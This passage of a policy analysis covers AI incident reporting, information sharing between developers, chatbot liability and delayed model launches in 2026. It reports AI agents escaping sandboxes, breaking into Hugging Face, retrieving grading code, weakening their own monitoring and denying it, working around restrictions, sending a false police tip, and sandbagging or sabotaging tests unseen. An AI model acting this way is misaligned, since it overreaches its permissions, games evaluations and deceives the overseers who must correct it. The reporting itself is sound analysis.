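The AI Office may not know the cause of the death by day 10. If A's developer resolves the incident on day 30, the final report isn't due until day 90. If a new version comes out every seven weeks, nearly two more could have come out by then.

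B's maker has the best claim to a warning. The AI Act requires model providers to give certain information to companies that build on their models, and those companies can complain to the European Commission if a provider breaks the rules. But the duty covers documentation and sets no deadline for passing on news of an accident.

E's developer must watch for incidents involving its own model, and the code calls for checking news reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It may therefore learn about A if the press reports the death. If A's developer fixes its chatbot quietly and the family doesn't go public, there may be no public record for E's developer to find.

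The AI Office could warn the others. A's developer must state in its report what, if anything, it recommends the authorities do, and it could recommend a warning. The office has to protect confidential information, but it could describe dangerous advice about two medicines without revealing how anyone's model works. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting on high-risk systems as an "early warning system", though it is meant to warn the authorities rather than other companies.

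The two state laws let officials pass reports to other parts of government, but neither mentions passing them to other developers. New York's new office may consider further requirements on "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The comma makes the phrase ambiguous. If the comma is a mistake, the office could ask developers to plan how they will share information after an incident, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a duty to warn.

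A warning could prevent a lot of harm. Suppose five chatbots share a fault that makes each give two dangerous answers a day, and the four developers other than A's would each need 60 days to find it by themselves. If A's developer warned them on day 3 and they fixed their chatbots by day 6, the warning would prevent 4 × 54 × 2 = 432 dangerous answers.

### Incidents with AI agents in 2026

News of a failure can take a long time to reach the people affected, as several incidents in 2026 showed. These incidents involved agents (models that carry out tasks through software), and many happened during companies' own tests or internal work.

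In mid-July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. The break-in was public within about a week, when Axios cited it as a sign that testing itself had become dangerous. In August, METR published a brief independent investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored.

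On July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that the blogger thezvi quoted in *AI #195* in November.

News of a breach took much longer to reach the Australian government. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

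Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by October 16. Most dated from May or June, and the company was still adding to the list in October. On October 20 it described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

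Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

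The two months in Philadelphia and the three in Australia don't show how long a company knew about a problem before it told anyone. A shorter legal deadline would help with slow notification but not slow detection, because the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the problem.

Probably none of these incidents met the American definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The closest case is the agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and denied doing so. The EU code fits the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches better, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it doesn't require those reports to be made public.

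In both developers' incidents, capable agents with access to real systems went around restrictions to finish a task. Most of OpenAI's listed cases happened before Anthropic's model sent the false tip in July. If OpenAI had already detected those cases, an early warning might have led Anthropic to limit its agents' internet access sooner. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations only after finding its own incidents. The companies may have warned each other privately, so this is only a plausible missed opportunity.

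The published cases don't show which developer's agents behave worst. OpenAI and Anthropic looked for incidents and disclosed them. A company that published none may have had fewer incidents, or it may not have looked.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The public AI Incident Database counts events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Its editors group several news reports about one event into a single incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Neither has access to companies' private logs.

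The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of how much people use AI, how often it causes harm, and the share of harmful events that reach the database. A rise in the total doesn't reveal which of these changed. Here is an invented example with one chatbot:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Harmful failures per million conversations | 1 | 0.5 |
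| Harmful failures | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reaches the database | 1% | 2% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 |

The database total triples even though each conversation is half as risky as before. The actual number of harmful failures rises by half.

The real figures leave the same uncertainty. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million in December 2024 to more than 800 million in October 2025. These figures give only a poor estimate of the change in incidents per user, a fall of about 40%, because the database also covers other AI systems, and weekly users don't measure how many conversations people have or how risky they are.

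To calculate a useful failure rate for chatbots, someone would need the number of conversations of a given kind, such as those about medicines, and a random sample of them in which to count failures. Only the companies have this information. The laws in the table above require reports of incidents but not of how much people used the product, so even a regulator with every report couldn't work out a rate from them. The EU code also lets a developer combine similar incidents in one report, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

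Incident databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. A single well-documented case of dangerous medical advice gives every other company something to test for, even if nobody knows how common such advice is.

### Sharing among the largest developers

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and concerning abilities.

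In the example with five chatbots, the agreement could help E's developer if E's and A's developers were both members. It would not directly help the makers of B, C and D, whose chatbots are the most likely to have inherited the fault from A. The Forum also concentrates on severe risks to public safety and national security, so a way to get weapons advice out of several models fits its focus better than bad advice about medicines.

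Competing companies could also break competition law by sharing launch dates or prices with one another. Describing a fault and sharing a test for it carries much less risk and gives the other companies what they need.

The EU code encourages cooperation without requiring it. Developers that sign it recognise the advantages of sharing test methods and the importance of working with companies that build on their models. They also recognise that this may involve agreements to share information.

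### How software companies handle shared flaws

Software security has an established practice, called coordinated disclosure, for flaws that affect several companies. Whoever finds a flaw tells the makers privately, gives them time to repair it, and then makes it public. If many products contain the flaw, a coordinator can contact all the makers and agree with them on one publication date.

In June 2017, researchers at Google privately told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about a design flaw, later named Spectre, that affected processors from all three. The companies spent months preparing repairs with large software makers. The flaw became public on January 3, 2018, six days before the agreed date, because outsiders had begun to work out what was wrong. Some smaller cloud companies learnt of it from the press. Sharing a flaw privately until repairs are ready can protect customers of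 several rivals at once, but the organiser has to decide whom to include, and each addition makes a leak more likely.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes adapting this practice to general-purpose AI. Outside researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of problems, not only ordinary security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone whose product might have the flaw.

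This last proposal would fill the gap in the example above. A researcher who found the dangerous advice in A would send one report, and the coordinator would forward it to the makers of all five chatbots. The coordinator would need to know which products might be affected, but distillation and overlapping training data are hard to detect from outside. If the fault is easy to test for, the coordinator could instead send the report to every chatbot maker willing to receive it, and each could check its own product.

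Chatbot faults also differ from software bugs in ways that complicate the process. A bug usually appears every time someone follows the same steps, but a chatbot may fail on only one attempt in twenty. A report therefore needs to include how many attempts the researcher made and on which version. A company may be able to block one wording of a question within hours but need months to retrain the model. Setting an agreed date can't get every downloaded copy of an open-weight model repaired, because some people running it won't hear about the problem or won't want the repair.

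### What makes aviation reporting work

Different airlines have also run into the same fault. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

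The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

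Reports to the system are confidential but not anonymous, so NASA's analysts can phone the sender with questions before removing the identifying details. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way. When a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts those who can correct it. It publishes other reports in a database and a newsletter.

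People therefore have a personal reason to report and little to fear, and they can see that their reports have an effect. The system also collects near misses, which are far more common than crashes and can reveal the same faults. Under the EU code, developers should also report patterns connected with an incident, such as data on near misses, but only after a serious incident.

Aviation's voluntary reporting system does not produce failure rates either, and NASA warns that the reports are not a representative sample. Officials can calculate accident rates using separate records of flights and hours flown, but chatbots have no public equivalent of those records.

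Parts of this could work for AI. An independent body with no power to fine anyone could take reports from engineers, content reviewers and deployers' staff, remove the names and send a warning to every chatbot maker. Other parts would be harder to copy. There are only a few leading developers, so readers might recognise a company from the details. The FAA can promise a pilot leniency because it is the authority the pilot fears most, but an AI company may be more afraid of private lawsuits, which a regulator can't waive for the people harmed.

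### Reasons to stay silent

Lawsuits are probably the strongest reason for a company to say little. A detailed report written days after an accident may contain guesses that later prove wrong, and an injured person's lawyers would want to see it. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to European data-breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is unclear whether the principle will hold in practice. The exemptions from public-records requests in California and New York don't guarantee confidentiality either, since a court might still order a company to hand over its own documents.

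Reporting failures can hurt a careful company's reputation. If one developer looks hard for incidents and publishes 19, while a rival looks less and publishes none, customers may conclude that the first is more dangerous. A common rule for what to look for and publish would reduce this problem. Companies also have a commercial reason not to help each other avoid failures. In Choi and colleagues' model of launch timing, a company with a safe product gains when a rival's product fails.

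The risk of helping attackers is a better argument for silence, but it applies only to some faults. If A's developer publishes a working method for getting past its safeguards, people can try it on the other four chatbots, which their makers may not have fixed yet. The method is more likely to work if the products are similar. This is a reason to warn the other makers privately first, then publish the method later or without the details. The other makers still need the warning because an attacker may find the same method independently.

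Secrecy about the mistaken advice on medicines protects almost no one, because no attacker is involved and people come to harm by asking ordinary questions. A short notice naming the two medicines and the mistake would let every chatbot maker test for it the same day, and it wouldn't have to identify the company or the person who died.

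## Who is responsible when a chatbot causes harm?

The United States has no general law on who pays when a chatbot harms someone, so injured people and state governments sue under older rules about carelessness, defective products and misleading claims. OpenAI alone faces dozens of private suits, but the rulings reported by early December 2026 mostly concern procedure, and in none of them did a court decide whether a company tested a chatbot too little. The older rules are harder to apply when several companies contributed to one product, or when the victim used several similar ones.

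### One answer, three companies

Suppose company A releases an open-weight model. Company B trains it further to answer health questions, which weakens some of its refusals, and rents the result to company C. C adds a system prompt and an app and sells the product as a general assistant. A user with epilepsy asks it how to stop taking a seizure medicine, follows the schedule it gives, and dies. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy made a similar allegation about ChatGPT, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, but OpenAI both develops and deploys that product.

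| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Original weights and refusals | Further training | System prompt, filters, warnings and app |
| Could know | Its own test results, but not how people use C's product | Whether its training weakened the refusals, if it checked | What users ask and what the assistant replies |
| Promised | Very little, since open licences usually disclaim any warranty | That the model suits health questions | That users can rely on the assistant |

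To win a negligence claim, the user's family must show that a company owed the user reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused the death. The family might argue that C saw users asking about medicines but added no medical filter, and that B never tested whether its training had weakened the model's refusals. The case against A is the hardest to make, because the family would have to show that A released a model with a danger it should have found, and that A's mistake still counts as a cause of the death despite B's changes.

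In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the product was defective when it left the company's hands and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A missing warning can also be a defect. Every company that sells the product commercially can be liable, so C may have to pay for a fault in A's weights. A is more like a component maker, who is liable if the component itself was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product.

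Because A's weights are public, experts could test who caused the answer. Suppose they asked A's original model and B's version the user's question 1,000 times each, and A's model gave a dangerous schedule twice while B's gave one 60 times. About 58 of B's 60 failures, or 97%, would be due to B's training. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a change that more than doubles the failure rate is strong evidence against the company that made the change. If A's model had failed 50 times, B's training would explain only 10 of the 60 failures. C could still be liable if an ordinary filter would have blocked the answer, because a death can have more than one legal cause. With a closed model, the family could run this test only if the developer had kept the exact version, and unannounced updates make that harder.

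Some companies in B's position advertise that their models don't refuse requests. Wright reports that Abliteration, the startup that modified Z.ai's GLM-5.3, promotes AI that "doesn't say no". Abliteration could hardly claim that it removed the safeguards by accident. Z.ai could argue that someone else deliberately removed them, and a claimant could reply that this was easy to foresee. A claimant who won against either company might still recover little money, since a startup may have few assets and a Chinese developer may have none within reach of an American court.

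### The American lawsuits

| Subject of the suit | Who is suing | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and psychological harm | Users and families, in twelve California cases | One San Francisco court took over all twelve in February 2026 |
| A man who killed his mother and himself | The man's estate | OpenAI failed to halt the case in April 2026 |
| Shooting at Florida State University | A victim's widow | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026, and the widow has replied |
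| ChatGPT's safety and marketing | Florida | Filed in June 2026 |
| ChatGPT's safety and marketing | Eight other states, separately | Filed on October 14, 2026 |
| Agents that attacked other companies | California | Filed on November 16, 2026 |

The twelve coordinated cases are mostly about GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. Coordination saves time but is not a finding of fault. The judge who granted it also paused the cases until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the claimants, announced three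 more suits on October 16, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

In the Florida State University shooting case, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow suing the company argues that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

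The most useful ruling so far came in May 2025, in a case against a different company, Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. A federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the company over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, which is A's position in the example. But this was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the companies settled in January 2026 before anyone had to prove the facts.

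State governments rely mainly on consumer protection law, which suits complaints about testing because a state can argue that a company misled the public about its tests without proving that a better test would have saved a particular person. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October accuse it of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on self-improving AI until OpenAI can show that the AI shares human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. Everything the states allege may have happened before OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August.

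California's suit concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not ChatGPT's answers to users. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and ran dangerous experiments without proper monitoring. It cites the July attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's admission to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

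California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the court could count violations differently. The state is also seeking the company's profits from the alleged violations and court orders requiring it to change its practices. Those orders could matter much more than the penalties.

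### Did OpenAI rush GPT-4o?

The most detailed claim of a rushed launch concerns GPT-4o. It appears in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), whose plaintiff has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt in 2025. The complaint alleges that Altman moved the launch forward to May 13, 2024, one day before a Google announcement, cut months of testing to a week, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegations.

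Their evidence varies in quality:

| Evidence | What it supports | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees' accounts in the press, 2024 | A one-week evaluation and a launch party planned before the results | Mostly anonymous |
| A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, 2024 | The process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it" | Concerns tests for catastrophic risks |
| Financial Times report, April 2025 | Testing had become "reckless" | That criticism was about o3, a later model |
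| Testimony in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, 2026 | Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without review by a safety board | Sworn, but about an earlier model |

OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, though the launch had been stressful for its staff. Outside testers had started work on the model about ten weeks before launch, so it must have received more than a week of testing.

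Even if the claim is true, Lines must connect it to his injury. The preparedness team tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and another month of those tests might not have revealed that the model would encourage a delusion over several weeks. His worst conversations took place in March 2025, ten months after the launch and after two updates that he himself describes. He also cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission was about an update released in April 2025.

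Lines may have a better case about what OpenAI did after the May 2024 launch, since that case doesn't depend on how long anyone tested the model beforehand. By March 2025, OpenAI had ten months of real conversations to learn from. Lines alleges that OpenAI's systems had stored his diagnosis and that the company could detect dangerous conversations but never stopped his.

### When a modifier takes on duties in Europe

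The EU's AI Act sets out which company must document a model and manage its risks. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, B becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. B's duties then cover only its own changes, unless the model belongs to the most advanced class. For a model like Kimi K2.5, the threshold would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider. C has separate duties as the provider of the finished system, such as telling users they are dealing with AI.

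The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm from products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. The new directive expressly includes software and AI. It also makes companies liable as manufacturers if they substantially modify a product outside the original maker's control. Because this test depends on whether the change adds to the danger, not on computing power, it could apply to B even where the AI Act's threshold doesn't.

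Several other changes would help the family in the example. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm. If A, B and C are all liable, the family can collect the full amount from any one of them.

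The directive exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's faults, so C couldn't avoid liability by blaming a hobbyist's free model. A's position is less clear if it gives the weights away but earns money by hosting the same model.

### When weak rivals set the standard

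A company accused of carelessness often argues that it followed common practice in its industry. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

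Fast followers can change what counts as customary testing in the industry. Suppose three developers each spend 20 days testing how their chatbots handle long conversations, and four fast followers then release similar products after three days of such tests. Three days is now typical, though the original developers have changed nothing. If one of them later cuts its own tests to three days, it can cite the four followers as evidence that this is customary. OpenAI made a similar comparison with other developers, though not as a legal defence, when it told reporters that its product had protections "that many other AI products lack" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

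Similar products can also help claimants. If two chatbots run on the same model and only one gives dangerous advice, the other is good evidence that a safer design was possible. Claimants could make a similar argument from the McGill audit, in which Claude produced far less harmful content than ChatGPT. The defendant would reply that a chatbot that refuses more requests is also less useful.

Industry custom carries less weight in product liability. California's Supreme Court held in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) that a jury may hear about industry practice when it weighs a design's risks and benefits, but following that practice is not a defence on its own. Under the new EU directive, a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available, when the company sold the product or while it still controlled it. This standard does not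 depend on what rivals usually do.

A company's own promises may hold it to a higher standard than industry custom does. Florida argues that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required more extensive evaluation than GPT-4o received. If courts accept such arguments, companies will have a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to write vaguer ones. A legal minimum for testing would limit the effect of both vague promises and weak industry custom, because neither could lower it.

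### When the victim used several chatbots

Many people ask more than one chatbot the same question. If two give the same wrong answer and the user relies on both, each may be a legal cause of the harm, and neither company can avoid liability by blaming the other. Responsibility is harder to assign when only one chatbot caused the harm and nobody can tell which.

California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had cancer that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she couldn't identify the one that had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would have to pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the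 pills. In a later case, the court confirmed that each company owes only its share, so the claimant bears the loss for companies that are missing or bankrupt.

The rule depends on the products being equally dangerous, which chatbots are not. Suppose three chatbots could have given the harmful answer, and the damages are $1 million:

| Chatbot | Market share | Dangerous answers per million | Payment by market share | Payment by share of dangerous answers |
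|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 1 | $500,000 | $128,000 |
| Y | 30% | 10 | $300,000 | $769,000 |
| Z | 20% | 2 | $200,000 | $103,000 |

Under market-share liability, X would pay the most because it is the most popular product, even though it is the safest. Dividing the damages by each chatbot's share of dangerous answers would be fairer and reward safety, but it requires failure rates that only the companies can measure. Courts have often refused to extend *Sindell* to products that differ in how dangerous they are, such as handguns.

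Market-share liability, as in *Sindell*, fits most closely when many companies run identical copies of one open-weight model. But if the fault is in the weights, the victim may not need it, because the same developer made every copy. It would be most useful if that developer were exempt from liability, bankrupt or out of reach.

Most victims won't need the rule, since a chatbot, unlike a pill, usually leaves a record. Lines's complaint quotes his conversations at length. The problem remains for people who delete their history or run a model on their own computer, and for someone hurt by an attacker who used several chatbots. Requiring companies to keep records for a fixed period would help many of these victims more than a new rule for dividing damages, but companies would then hold more private conversations.

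### Proposals to assign responsibility

Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to A, B and C but doesn't divide the blame among them.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer.

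A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This rule fits an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, but it fits the epilepsy example poorly because the person harmed was a user and the harm came from advice. It also raises the question of who counts as the developer once B has modified A's model.

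States have moved faster than Congress. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Most require measures such as crisis referrals and reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and leave enforcement to attorneys general, who often lack staff. Virginia's SB 796, which legislators sent for further study, would also let injured people sue for damages and let the state seek up to $50,000 per violation per day. But it covers only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users, which would exclude a small company in C's position. JCOTS recommends that any new bill clearly cover both developers and deployers.

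OpenAI has asked for rules that apply to the whole industry. Developers also worry that the threat of lawsuits will lead to chatbots that refuse to answer useful questions, including medical ones. Those that release open weights also object that they can't monitor or recall a model after release. Meta and others raised this objection to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Under the bill's final version, the original developer would have stayed responsible for a modified model unless whoever modified it had spent more than $10 million on further training.

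The objection is strong only for changes that A couldn't foresee. If open release ended all liability, a developer could avoid paying for the harm a dangerous model caused by giving the model away. Responsibility could instead depend on what each party controlled. A would be responsible for dangers it could have found by testing the model without its refusals, B for what its training changed, and C for the finished product. So that victims don't have to work out who was responsible for what, a law could let them collect all their damages from C, which would then recover what it could from A and B.

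That only works if C can pay, so it might require insurance. Similarity makes chatbots harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 100 deployers, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10 million claim. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than five claims in a year is below one in a thousand. If all 100 products share one model and fail together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion at once.

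## What has delayed a launch?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back or withdrew several models even though rivals had similar ones or were close to having them. Each time the main concern was hacking, and the restriction lasted between two weeks and about two months. China makes most new public chatbots wait for a review, which focuses on banned content. American politicians and executives have proposed requiring every leading developer to wait or get approval before launching, but none of the proposals was law by early December.

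| Model | What prompted the restriction | Who imposed it | Time until general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic | About nine weeks, from early April to June 9, and then only with added safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | A way around its safeguards | US Commerce Department | 19 days, from June 12 to July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | Its hacking skills, before the government had settled its testing rules | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days, from June 26 to July 9 |
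| GPT-6 Astra | A possible "critical" hacking ability | OpenAI | About four weeks, from August 7 to early September |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations but not to the public, so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The organisations included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use.

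Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched open-source software and reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain it. By May 22, the maintainers had fixed 75 of these (14%), and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

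On June 2, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. Seven days later, it released Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. Anthropic says it had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch and that its own and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what changed in the final week.

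OpenAI responded by copying the restriction. On May 7 it began offering a small group of vetted teams GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model that refuses fewer security tasks. Days earlier, its chief executive had dismissed Anthropic's approach, according to The Machine Herald (2026). Anthropic kept selling its less capable models and released Opus 4.7 to the public in April, so holding back Mythos cost it less than a full pause would have.

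### Claude Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it blocked everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners could use.

The Commerce Department used its powers over exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented, because the department had long held that using software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

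A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could write the same code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order withdrew one product for something that several products still on the market could do. This argument from marginal risk comes from the company with the most to gain from it. The government hasn't published the order or its evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence.

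Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The US testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. On June 26 the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises.

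OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, gained little from the suspension because the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 as well. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies, each with government approval. It objected that this should not become the normal process, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It opened the model to the public on July 9, after CAISI tested it further. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government had given permission, saying none was necessary. Chinese developers faced no such request. As the Fable ban ended, one of their models matched a leading American model on important hacking tests, Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models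 are back* reports.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest danger level for hacking in its safety framework. It decided to slow the model's development and voluntarily told the White House (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. The company had other reasons for caution, since different models had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. Staff moved risky work into more isolated systems and extended automated monitoring. They are expected to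 stop an activity if they can't dismiss a top-level alarm as false within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on September 3, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get access within days. In a pre-release simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But its written reasoning revealed less about what it was doing. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious but still released the model.

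Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. Days before OpenAI described it, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models the week Astra launched, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI never published Astra's original launch date, so nobody outside the company knows how long the launch was delayed.

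### How a staged release works

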